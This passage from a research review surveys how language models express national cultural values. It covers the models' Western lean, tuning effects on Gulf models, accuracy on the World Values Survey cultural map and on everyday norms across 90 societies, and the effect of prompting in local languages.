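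On the 19 actions, the models were more similar to Americans than to Chinese people, by about 0.30 on a measure that works like a correlation. A model's country of origin changed that gap by only 0.03, so origin seems to matter little, even though the Chinese government requires models to embed socialist values.

The result fits the training-text explanation if Chinese developers use much of the same web text as American ones. It would also make sense if they tuned their models on similar example answers. The study compared only two nations, so it doesn't show whether the Chinese models are closest to Americans or, like Claude, even closer to Germans.

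Studies that use Hofstede's dimensions mostly agree, with one exception. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that both DeepSeek and GPT models were closer to the United States than to China when prompted in English. But *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared models in their "native" languages and found that Qwen matched Chinese values on every dimension, while DeepSeek often resembled American models. This difference between two Chinese developers' models suggests that the developers' choices of data and tuning matter more than their location.

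Researchers have tested European models less. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Mistral-7B, from a French company, scored the same as GPT-4o on self-expression but was more traditional. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, the larger Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries studied, including France. Neither result suggests that a model from a French company will reflect French values.

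*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about training text. The study told ten models to answer as people from 20 countries and found that they represented a country better when more web content existed in its main language. However, the United States is far ahead of every other country on both measures, so it alone may account for much of the correlation. National wealth also correlated strongly with how well the models represented a country. Because the study told the models which country to represent, its findings may not explain the values they express by default.

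### Models built in the Gulf

Arabic models allow a clearer test, because their developers have tried to reflect local values. Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, collected 1,623 questions in Arabic on subjects where Arab and Western expectations differ, such as religion, modesty and family. Native speakers from five Arab countries then rated six models' answers from 1 to 5 for how appropriate they were for Arab users.

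Google's Gemini 3.1 scored 3.84 and Fanar 2.0, a model from Qatar, scored 3.83, but raters marked them down for different reasons. When raters gave Gemini a low score, 28% of their explanations cited a secular or Western framing and only 6% a factual or scriptural error. For Fanar, 6% cited framing and 29% cited errors. GPT-5 scored 3.55, and raters gave a mix of reasons similar to Gemini's. Two other Gulf models, Allam and Jais, scored 3.47 and 3.06, so models developed in the region do not always rate higher.

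The researchers then looked for the source of Fanar's values. Fanar's developers had built an earlier version, Fanar-1, by training Google's Gemma 2 further on Arabic text and then tuning it on example answers. The researchers replaced that tuning with a general set of example conversations, translated into Arabic and without specifically Arab content. They did the same with Gemma 2 and Qwen3, and used an automatic scorer based on the human ratings to judge the results.

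| Base model | Developer's own tuning | General tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-1 | 3.35 | 2.69 | −0.66 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.91 | 2.63 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3 | 2.68 | 2.52 | −0.16 |

With the same general tuning, Fanar-1 scored only 0.06 higher than Gemma 2, so the additional Arabic text contributed very little. Fanar's own tuning contributed 0.66. This is the strongest evidence here that example answers shape a model's values more than the language of its training text does. However, several of the researchers work on Fanar, most of the questions came from its users, and the ratings measured appropriateness, not agreement with Arab survey answers. Text that developers add late in training may also have less influence than text a model learns from at the start.

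### Before and after tuning

Developers usually tune a model in two stages, first training it on example answers and then using people's ratings to reinforce the answers people prefer. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both stages by asking them 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the issue.

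Training a Llama model on example answers from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of the training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained on another collection, Alpaca. This suggests that Chinese models could come to resemble American ones without their developers intending it, by picking up positions from conversations with American chatbots.

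The second stage usually changed the models' values less. On abortion, no stance shifted by more than 0.13. The researchers attribute this to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers typically express similar values. When they used pairs with clearly different values, the second stage did shift the model. Human feedback can therefore change a model's values, but only if raters choose between answers that express different ones.

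This casts doubt on an early suggestion by Tao and colleagues. They noted that GPT-3.5-turbo was considerably more secular than GPT-3, and proposed that the human feedback OpenAI used to train the newer model was responsible. But OpenAI also changed other things between the two models. GPT-3 already leaned towards self-expression, so that part of the default position can't have originated with this kind of feedback.

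Comparisons between base models, which developers have not yet tuned, and their tuned versions also suggest that tuning influences models' default positions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports David Rozado's finding that tuned models lean left on political tests while base models are nearly neutral. A base model's neutral score can be misleading, though, because nearly random answers also average out near the centre.

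Tuning pushes models in different directions, so it does not always make them more individualistic. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined whether models put personal preferences or cultural norms first. Tuning made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more favourable to personal preferences, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more inclined to follow cultural norms.

Tuning seems to make answers more uniform. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had a Llama model answer World Values Survey questions as thousands of different people. Before tuning, its answers were 1.22 times as spread out as real respondents' answers. After training on example answers, they were 0.59 times as spread out. The study gave each simulated person a country and a set of values, so it did not measure default positions. But a similar loss of variety would help explain why Claude gave the same answer five times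 in a row.

### Written principles

Anthropic trains Claude partly with a constitution, a list of written principles that the model uses to judge and revise its own answers. Pourdavood argues that this explains Claude's extreme answers. A principle such as choosing the least discriminatory response sets no limit, so a model that applies it consistently will pick the end of the scale. Human raters would instead pull a model towards their average opinion.

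The argument is plausible, but the study tested only Claude models, so it can't show that a constitution makes the difference. Other evidence counts against the argument. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, four models not made by Anthropic (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini) also rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model than the one Pourdavood tested, was closer to the centre of the horizontal axis than eight of the other nine models.

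Written principles can also promote other values. *FanarGuard* (2025), a Qatari paper, includes one instruction to give answers that respect Arab and Middle Eastern traditions and another to give Western liberal answers. If principles do shape a model's default position, the values it leans toward depend on who writes them.

### The survey format

Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the Western lean comes more from the test than from the training text. They asked all their questions in English, and models from China leaned the same way as American ones. Their Arabic model, AceGPT-7B, refused one question. When they filled in the middle of the scale for that answer, the model landed near East Asian and Eastern European countries and not near any Arab one. They don't treat this position as reliable. The Fanar experiment also suggests that additional Arabic text may have little effect on a model's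 values, which would be another explanation for the result.

How models are prompted affects how readily they take a position. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) used practical dilemmas because direct survey questions often produce neutral or cautious answers. Pourdavood found that Claude refused 15% of the time when instructed to complete a survey, and 44% of the time without that instruction. But on the 33 questions Claude answered both with and without the instruction, its answers were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98).

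The Western lean also appears outside English multiple-choice questions. Claude's advice in ordinary conversation leaned the same way as its survey answers, and Arab raters criticized the secular framing of free answers that Gemini and GPT-5 had written in Arabic. The survey format can explain part of how extreme the lean looks, because it compares single answers with national averages, but it does not explain the lean's direction.

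## Do models separate the clusters when a country is named?

After measuring the default positions of GPT models, Tao and colleagues (2024) asked the map's ten questions again, naming each country or territory in the prompt. For GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, this brought the answers closer to the survey results in 71% to 81% of cases. The models could therefore use a country's name, but these percentages don't show how much error remained. They also understate the models' success with countries near their default position. GPT-4o was already so close to Finland by default that naming Finland could hardly help.

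To reproduce the cluster structure, a model has to place nations about as far apart as surveys do, and in the same arrangement. Two studies from September 2026 tested this with much newer models. One found that models place countries fairly accurately on the cultural map, but the other found that they represent national differences in everyday norms poorly.

### Forty countries on the map

Daryani and colleagues asked four models to estimate how adults in each of 40 countries would answer the map's questions. The researchers chose countries that the WVS had surveyed at least three times since about 1999, including in its latest wave.

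Their map uses smaller units than Tao and colleagues' map. Most countries lie within 0.7 units of the centre on each axis, and the average distance from the centre is 0.40 units. Someone who knew nothing about individual countries and put all 40 at the centre would therefore have an average error of 0.40 units.

| Model | Average error | Spread ratio, vertical axis | Spread ratio, horizontal axis | Lag behind latest survey |
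|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 1.09 | 0.97 | 4.5 years |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 7.0 years |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 6.0 years |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 4.7 years |

Placing every country at the centre gives an error of 0.40, and all four models did much better than that. Gemini's error was 62% smaller and Qwen's was 40% smaller. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' real positions, so most of this accuracy comes from naming the country.

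The researchers don't report how strongly the models' coordinates correlate with the survey's, but their figures for errors, average biases and spreads imply a correlation of roughly 0.9 for each model. The models' coordinates therefore account for about 80% of the variation between countries. Wealth alone would probably not predict the survey's coordinates this well, because economic factors explained far less of the variation on the vertical axis in Inglehart and Welzel's data. The two studies cover different countries and years, so the comparison is loose.

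Accuracy differed more between countries than between models. Averaged over the four models, the error was 0.09 for Iran and about 0.10 for Brazil, Kyrgyzstan and Russia. It was largest for Thailand (0.40), South Korea (0.35), Japan (0.34), Taiwan (0.31) and Egypt (0.30). Egypt's survey position is less certain because the data lacked its answers on God, abortion and homosexuality.

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all belong to the map's Confucian zone. A shortage of text is unlikely to explain their large errors, since Daryani and colleagues note that most of the worst-placed countries have languages with plenty of text on the web. Naming Taiwan barely changed Qwen's answers. The model placed Taiwan 0.05 units from where it placed adults in general, and 0.32 units from Taiwan's real position.

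Some of the default lean towards self-expression also remained when the prompt named a country. On average, Claude placed countries 0.04 units too far in that direction, GPT-5.5 0.09 and Qwen 0.12, while Gemini showed no such bias. On the vertical axis, Qwen placed countries slightly too far towards secular values, and the other three placed them slightly too far towards traditional ones. A bias that affects all countries equally shifts the whole map without changing the distances between countries, so it distorts the clusters less than compression does.

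### What compression does to the map

The spread ratios in the table measure compression. Each is the standard deviation of the model's 40 coordinates divided by the standard deviation of the survey's. A ratio of 1 means the model's coordinates are as widely spread as the survey's.

A model can have a low average error and still compress the differences between countries. Suppose surveys place two countries at +0.30 and −0.30 on the vertical axis. A model with a ratio of 0.65 would place them at about +0.20 and −0.20. Each placement would be off by only about 0.10, but the gap between the countries would shrink from 0.60 to about 0.40.

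Claude Opus 4.8 had the second-lowest error but compressed the vertical axis, on which religious heritage matters most, to a ratio of 0.65. On the horizontal axis, Qwen's ratio was also clearly below 1 and Claude's was marginally so, though Claude's compression there was no longer clear when the prompt also named the survey year. The other five ratios were consistent with no compression.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) found a more general shortfall with Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. When the model was told to answer as the average person from each of ten countries, its answers moved towards that country's position on the map but consistently stopped short of it. Nine of the ten countries, including Sweden, Japan, Ghana and Jordan, lie on the map's outer edge.

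Choosing countries at the edge makes this result more likely, because most errors for those countries are towards the centre. The method may also matter, since Abels and colleagues asked for an average person's answers, while Daryani and colleagues asked how a whole population would answer.

Abels and colleagues also drew 2,000 simulated respondents for each of several countries. Many fell on exactly the same points on the map, while real respondents from those countries are scattered widely across it. Placing nations too close together and showing too little variety within them are separate faults, and correcting one does not necessarily correct the other.

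As a remedy, they described individuals instead of naming a country. They turned real respondents' answers to the map's questions into short descriptions of each person's values, then had models answer other WVS questions as those people. This reduced errors for most combinations of model and country, especially for countries such as Ghana. Adding the person's nationality made only a modest further difference. Because the method supplies the model with survey data, its success doesn't show that the model had already learned how Ghanaians differ from Swedes.

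### Positions from earlier surveys

A country's values change, so a model may place the country where it was in an earlier year. For the 36 countries that had moved noticeably, Daryani and colleagues identified the survey wave whose result was closest to each model's answer. The latest wave was the closest for 36% of these countries with Claude, 42% with GPT-5.5, and a little under 60% with Gemini and Qwen. Averaged over countries, the closest wave was 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one.

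This measure probably exaggerates how out of date the models are. The closest wave can be older than the latest survey but never newer, so even random errors produce a positive lag. Claude's average distance was 0.180 from the latest wave and 0.184 from the one before it, a difference too small to date its answers precisely. But all four models fit the latest wave best on average and older waves progressively worse, so their answers for most countries reflect fairly recent values.

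Naming the year of the latest survey in the prompt helped little, changing each model's average error by less than 0.01. When the researchers also asked about earlier years, the models usually moved countries in the right general direction, towards secular and self-expression values, but not far enough. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the typical movement was 45% of the real distance for Claude and 68% for Qwen, with the other two models in between.

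Six countries had turned back at some point: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. In seven of the 24 combinations of country and model, the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right time. Chance would produce about eight, because a third of all turns would be that sharp if each step pointed in a random direction. Only four of the seven paths also covered at least half the real distance: those of Claude and GPT-5.5 for Japan, GPT-5.5 for Indonesia and Gemini for Jordan.

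Historians and sociologists therefore shouldn't use these models to estimate what Indians or Zimbabweans believed twenty years ago. The errors in timing matter less when comparing countries today, because nations usually differ from each other more than any one of them changes in a few years.

### 150 everyday situations in 90 societies

The cultural map covers broad values such as religiosity and trust. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested much more specific judgements. Its benchmark was a 2023–2024 survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as laughing, arguing and kissing, are in 10 situations, such as a party or a bus ride, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5.

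The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating for each scenario in each society. They queried each model five times per estimate and averaged the results. After exploring GPT-5's data, they registered in advance which findings they expected the other three models to confirm.

Within each society, the models' estimates correlated with the real ratings at 0.83 to 0.87 across the 150 scenarios, so they separated acceptable from unacceptable behaviour well. But a model could do this without any information about particular societies, because some behaviour is inappropriate nearly everywhere. The harder test is whether a model can identify which societies accept a given scenario more.

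| Model | Spread of estimates relative to survey | Correlation across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Some of the survey's spread is sampling noise, because a typical average came from only 54 people. Correcting for this noise raises the ratios of estimated to measured differences slightly, to between 0.47 and 0.54. A similar correction raises the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

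The weak correlations are the more serious problem. When information is limited, estimates close to the average minimise squared errors. If estimates correlate with the truth at 0.3, they should vary only 0.3 times as much as the truth. These models' estimates vary more than that, so stretching them to match the survey's spread would make the errors larger. But if Claude Opus 4.8's correlation on the cultural map is near 0.9, stretching its compressed vertical coordinates would make most of them more accurate.

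Results varied greatly by behaviour. The table gives GPT-5's correlations for some of the 15 behaviours, averaged over the ten situations. The last column shows how often people who named a concern called the behaviour vulgar rather than inconsiderate or senseless.

| Behaviour | Correlation across societies | Called vulgar |
|---|---|---|
| Kissing on the mouth | 0.62 | 55% |
| Flirting | 0.58 | 46% |
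| Swearing | 0.42 | 46% |
| Listening to music on headphones | 0.31 | 10% |
| Arguing | 0.16 | 15% |
| Using a mobile phone | 0.12 | 8% |
| Reading a newspaper | 0.11 | 8% |
| Talking | 0.07 | 13% |

The other three models ranked the behaviours similarly. The link with vulgarity remained when Eriksson and colleagues controlled for how much societies disagree about each behaviour, so it isn't explained only by societies disagreeing more about kissing than about talking, which would give a model more variation to predict. The researchers suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour, so models encounter more text about them. That explanation is tentative because the study covered only 15 behaviours.

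The estimates were also somewhat more accurate for more developed societies. Much of this advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for how typical a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. A model that gave every society roughly the average norms would also make smaller errors for typical societies, so the advantage is weak evidence of special knowledge about more developed ones.

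Students made up 70% of the survey's average sample, so the models might have described each society correctly while the survey did not. Two checks count against this as the main explanation. When the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its answers with those of students, the correlation across societies was 0.30, barely above the 0.28 for the general prompt. The survey's national averages for belief in God, freedom of choice and gender equality also correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from representative surveys. If the survey measured everyday norms about as well, a model with perfect knowledge of each nation should reach a correlation far above 0.3.

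### Local languages and no society named

Eriksson and colleagues first prompted the models in English, but participants had answered in their own languages. The researchers therefore repeated the test in local languages for 16 societies and 30 scenarios.

| Model | Spread ratio, English | Spread ratio, local language | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
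| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Using local languages brought the spread of the ratings closer to the survey's, but much of the added variation had little to do with real differences between societies. Claude's spread doubled, while its correlation with the survey's ratings rose by only about 0.04. A language can shift a model's ratings up or down for reasons unrelated to local norms, which makes societies look more different without making the ratings more accurate.

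To separate the two effects, the researchers asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four of their languages. Using each society's own language instead of English made the added differences match the survey better in two models but not in the other two. None of the changes was large compared with its margin of error. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were another check because participants in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the real differences between the two societies in English or Arabic.

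When the prompt named no society, three models gave ratings closest to those they had given for the United States. Claude's were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. These default ratings matched Americans' actual survey ratings less closely. Among the 90 societies surveyed, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in similarity to the models' ratings.

### Why the two studies disagree

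Neither study tests why models do so much better on the map than on everyday norms, so any explanation is an inference. Differences between the models tested are an unlikely explanation, because three of the four developers are the same in both studies and their models are close in version. More plausible explanations are the different measures, the different subject matter and the publicity around the WVS.

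Part of the gap comes from averaging. Each axis of the map combines several answers, so errors in single questions partly cancel out, while Eriksson and colleagues scored each scenario separately. Consider a simple case in which all the questions measure the same underlying difference between countries and the model's errors on them are unrelated. If r is the correlation for one question, the correlation for the average of k questions is

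√k × r ÷ √(1 + (k − 1) × r²)

If each of five questions has a correlation of r = 0.3, averaging them raises the correlation to 0.58. That is a large improvement, but reaching 0.9 would require a correlation of about 0.68 on each question, slightly above GPT-5's 0.62 on the kissing question.

Daryani and colleagues found less compression on the map than on single questions. Averaging also can't explain this difference. When errors cancel out, a model's estimates become less spread out, so in this simple case compression should look worse on the map.

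The subject matter probably explains much of the rest. People publicly debate religion, abortion and homosexuality, and often compare countries on them. Few people write about whether Peruvians or Koreans mind someone reading a newspaper on a bus. The results for kissing and flirting fit this explanation, because sexual behaviour is closer to the map's questions about morality than the other topics are.

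Published survey results could have the same effect. Researchers have published WVS findings by country and many versions of the cultural map for decades, and models may have learned these from their training text. Everyday norms have had far less coverage, and the 90-society survey finished only in 2024. Models seem unlikely to recall exact results, though, because naming the survey year did not improve accuracy. A model could still have learned that Sweden is at the upper right of the map without remembering any percentages.

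The two teams also asked for different kinds of answers. Daryani and colleagues had the models state the share of people choosing each option, which Meister and colleagues found to be the most accurate method for opinion surveys. Eriksson and colleagues asked for a single average. They also tried a scale from 0 to 100 and a more direct question, and found much the same compression each time, but they did not ask for shares.

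Some of these explanations would be easy to test:

- **Averaging:** Researchers could correlate the models' estimates with the survey for each of the map's ten questions separately. Daryani and colleagues have published the outputs this would need.
- **Subject matter:** The everyday-norms survey also asked about belief in God and gender equality. If models estimated those answers well for the same 90 samples, using the same kind of prompt, the samples and the prompt could not be to blame for the poor results on norms.
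- **Published results:** Models could predict a new survey wave before anyone publishes it, including value questions that no earlier wave had asked. Accuracy would fall sharply on the new questions if it depended on remembering old results.

Until someone runs these tests, high accuracy on the map is weak evidence that a model understands a country's customs in general.

### Do models form the same groups of countries?

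Errors and correlations measure how well a model places individual countries. To test whether it reproduces clusters, researchers can group countries by their survey answers, group them again by the model's answers, and compare the two groupings.

A common measure for this is the adjusted Rand index, which looks at pairs of countries. Suppose the survey puts Sweden, Norway and Denmark in one group and Russia, Bulgaria and Serbia in another. The model puts Sweden and Norway in one group and everyone else, including Denmark, in the other. Six countries form 15 pairs:

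1. The survey puts 6 pairs together, 3 in each group.
2. The model puts 7 pairs together, 1 in the small group and 6 in the large one.
3. Four pairs are together in both groupings: Sweden and Norway, and the three pairs among Russia, Bulgaria and Serbia.
4. Random groupings of the same sizes would share 6 × 7 ÷ 15 = 2.8 pairs on average.
5. The index takes the average of 6 and 7, which is 6.5, as the maximum.

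index = (4 − 2.8) ÷ (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32

Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average. In an example this small, a single misplaced country lowers the index to 0.32. If the model instead swapped Denmark and Russia, the two groupings would share 2 pairs, fewer than the 2.4 expected by chance, so the index would be −0.11.

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) applied this index to moral judgements. For 55 countries, they took the average answers to 19 WVS questions about whether actions such as divorce, bribery and euthanasia can be justified. They then measured the probability that five models assigned to people in each country approving or disapproving of each action. Finally, they clustered the countries by the survey's scores and, separately, by each model's scores.

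The index ranged from −0.07 to 0.29, so the models' groups had little in common with the survey's. Qwen scored highest, but its score fell to about −0.01 when the researchers used only the most controversial topics or only the least controversial ones. On a separate Pew Research Center survey of moral views in 39 countries, no model scored above 0.13 across all topics.

These results are mainly of historical interest. The largest model tested was GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. The human groupings are also questionable, because the researchers replaced missing answers with 0 on a scale that starts at 1 ("never justifiable"). A country where many people declined to answer would therefore look stricter than it is.

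*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, included larger models. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the WVS at 0.50 and with the Pew survey at 0.62. But these figures combine all countries and topics, so a model could do well by rating theft as worse than divorce everywhere. Combined figures can therefore hide weak agreement on how countries differ. Eriksson and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 within societies but around 0.3 between them. The companion study's published cluster analysis groups the models instead of the countries, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o forms the right groups of nations.

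Even with better models, an index based on groups would miss large errors within a group, while a tiny change in scores can move a country near the boundary into a different group. Comparing the distances between countries' scores avoids both problems.

### Distances between WEIRD nations and the rest

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared such distances for 13 questions about what can be justified, from dodging bus fares to abortion and political violence. They asked GPT-4o-mini each question ten times in every survey language without naming a country, unlike the other studies of national differences here. They represented each country by its mix of languages, so Switzerland was about 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian.

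The distance between two countries is the square root of their average squared difference across the questions. Suppose there were only two questions. If one country averaged 9 on homosexuality and 2 on bribery, and another averaged 2 on both, the distance between them would be √((7² + 0²) ÷ 2), or 4.9. If the model answered 7 and 5 on homosexuality and gave the same answer on bribery in both languages, the distance between its answers would be only 1.4.

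The broadest division in the survey data was between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world, and distances between these two groups were generally smaller in the model's answers. Distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly, except between countries that share a language.

You would expect roughly this pattern from a model that expresses similar values in every language, with some random variation between languages. The similarity would shrink the large gap between the groups, while the random variation could replace or exceed the smaller differences within them. The study does not test this explanation.

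Most of the shrinkage came from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the model's answers clustered around values typical of WEIRD countries. The model condemned bribery, tax fraud and similar offences almost equally in every language. But on political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

The design limits what the study can show about clusters. All Spanish-speaking countries receive the same answers, so Mexico and Argentina are necessarily identical and Spain is nearly identical to both, which largely removes the distinction between Spain and Latin America. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model, and the result reflects its default position in different languages more than what it would answer if told to describe Mexico.

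### Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox and Confucian countries

None of these studies tests each religious zone separately. Eriksson and colleagues compare four world regions and put all of Europe in one of them. Vicario and colleagues contrast WEIRD countries with the rest. Abels and colleagues show the zones on their map but score only individual countries, and none of their ten countries belongs to Catholic Europe.

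Daryani and colleagues' study of 40 countries also includes no countries from Catholic Europe, though it has Germany and the Netherlands from Protestant Europe, and Romania, Russia, Serbia and Ukraine from Orthodox Europe. High accuracy across the whole sample therefore can't show that models distinguish Protestant from Catholic countries. Those two groups differ only weakly in the surveys, so even an accurate model should show only a small difference.

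Orthodox and Protestant countries should be easier to tell apart, though a model could separate them using only their wealth and political history. The low error for Russia is encouraging but concerns only one country. The evidence for the Confucian zone is discouraging, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are among the five countries that the models placed least accurately. The models may still separate these countries from Europe, because the direction of the 0.3-unit error is unknown and it could either widen or narrow the gap.

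A proper test would run Inglehart and Baker's regression twice, once with the survey's coordinates and once with the model's. If the model had learned about heritage separately from wealth, the gap between Orthodox and Catholic countries after controlling for the other factors would be about the same size in both. If it had learned only that richer countries are more secular and tolerant, that gap would shrink towards zero with the model's coordinates.

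The sample would need many more European countries than the WVS alone covers. The European Values Study could supply them because it includes the same questions. Pairs of countries with similar incomes and political histories would be especially informative. For example, Catholic Croatia and Orthodox Serbia were both part of communist Yugoslavia and have closely related languages, though Croatia is now richer.

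## Whether the language of the prompt brings its culture with it

Poles write most Polish text. A language model learns to continue text the way its training text continued, so a question in Polish might draw out opinions that Poles tend to express, even if the question mentions no country. If so, people who use a chatbot in their own language would get answers closer to their own culture's values without asking for them.

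A similar effect occurs with facts. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) describes research on mBERT, a small multilingual model older than ChatGPT. The model was more likely to answer with information from a particular culture when researchers asked in that culture's language.

### Shared languages and translated text

Several of the most widely used languages are spoken in many nations. A prompt in Spanish doesn't reveal whether the user is Argentine, Colombian or Mexican, and one in English could come from a Kenyan or an American. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) could not test the effect of switching to a local language for Nigeria, where English is the official language.

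Translation further weakens the link between a language and its culture. A Polish translation of an American article keeps the article's American assumptions. Developers can also translate the example answers they use for tuning, as the researchers did in the Fanar experiment.

Much of a model's training text about Polish values may be in English, so an English prompt that names Poland could draw on more relevant text than a prompt in Polish. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn cite a similar suggestion by Kharchenko and colleagues, who warn that such text describes a culture from the outside and may encourage stereotypes.

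### Ten models in eleven languages

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn compared the two kinds of prompt directly. They put 24 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and 39 from the WVS to ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They paired each of eleven languages with one country, such as Turkish with Turkey, and had native speakers check the translations.

Each model answered in the local language as "a human", in the local language as a person from the country, and in English as a person from the country. The researchers also tried not specifying a perspective, but the models then switched between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4 sometimes called leisure very important and sometimes called it not important at all because an AI doesn't need any. The researchers excluded these answers from their comparisons with people.

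They made those comparisons in two ways. For each question or Hofstede dimension, they correlated the model's answers with the survey results across countries. For each country, they correlated the model's answers with that country's averages across 23 WVS questions. The second test is easier because, as with everyday norms, a model can do well on it without telling countries apart.

| Prompt | Across countries, Hofstede | Across countries, WVS | Across questions, WVS |
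|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Local language, country named | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| English, country named | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Naming a country worked better than switching language on every measure. Doing both was worse than naming the country in an English prompt on the first two measures and, on average, only 0.02 better on the third. The effect on the third measure varied by country. Using Chinese as well as naming China raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.53, but using Russian as well as naming Russia lowered it from 0.46 to 0.39.

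The models did not ignore the language. Changing it moved their answers about as much as changing the named country did, but mostly in directions unrelated to the surveys. On Hofstede's questions, the standard deviation of the answers was 21% of their average when only the language changed, and 15% when only the country named in English changed. If language added pure noise to the effect of the country's name, the correlation of 0.53 would fall to

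0.53 × 0.15 ÷ √(0.15² + 0.21²) = 0.31

The measured figure was 0.28. The calculation is rough, because the spreads describe single questions and the correlations describe whole dimensions.

The language of the prompt predicted national values better on some subjects than on others. When the prompt named no country, the correlation between the models' answers and national averages was 0.55 for the importance of religion, 0.62 for casual sex, and −0.24 for the benefits of science and technology. These figures are imprecise because each rests on at most eleven countries.

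The translations may explain part of the match on casual sex. The official German version asks about frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, which is more specific than the English wording. A model prompted in German therefore answers the same question as the German respondents did, rather than the slightly different English one.

### The pull towards four countries

Whatever the prompt, the models' answers fitted people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan much better than people in the other seven countries. For each of those seven, the next table compares how well the answers intended for that country fitted its own people with how well they fitted Germans.

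| Intended country | Local language only: own people | Local language only: Germans | Named in English: own people | Named in English: Germans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| China | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| India | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Iran | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Russia | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Turkey | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

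Only an English request for an Arab perspective produced answers closer to the intended country than to Germany. Even those answers fitted Iranians (0.67) better than Egyptians (0.48). The Egyptian figures are less certain because the survey in Egypt left out the four questions, of 23, on homosexuality, prostitution, casual sex and sex before marriage.

In ten of the eleven countries, prompting in the local language made the responses fit the country's people at least slightly better. The exception was Russia, where responses to Russian prompts fitted worse than responses to prompts in the other languages, by 0.10 on average.

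Japanese survey answers to these questions are close to those of the other three favoured countries, although Japan seems out of place among them. A model that takes neutral positions on most subjects and tolerant ones on a few will give answers similar to those of all four. The pattern held for all ten models, including those from China and France.

### The same test on newer models

The ten models are now old, but prompting in a country's language works little better with more recent ones. Wedgwood and colleagues asked four models WVS questions in seven languages, first without naming a country and then asking the model to predict how someone from a named country would answer. They measured how far each answer moved from the model's default answer in English, and whether it ended up closer to the survey responses. In the table, positive changes in fit are improvements.

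| Model | Movement, language only | Change in fit, language only | Change in fit, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | +0.012 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | +0.034 |

Shared languages can't fully explain the poor results for language, because the researchers compared the language-only answers with those of everyone interviewed in that language. For example, they compared answers to Arabic prompts with those of all Arabic speakers in the survey, not just Egyptians. The study asked about named countries only in the local languages, so it doesn't show whether English would have worked better.

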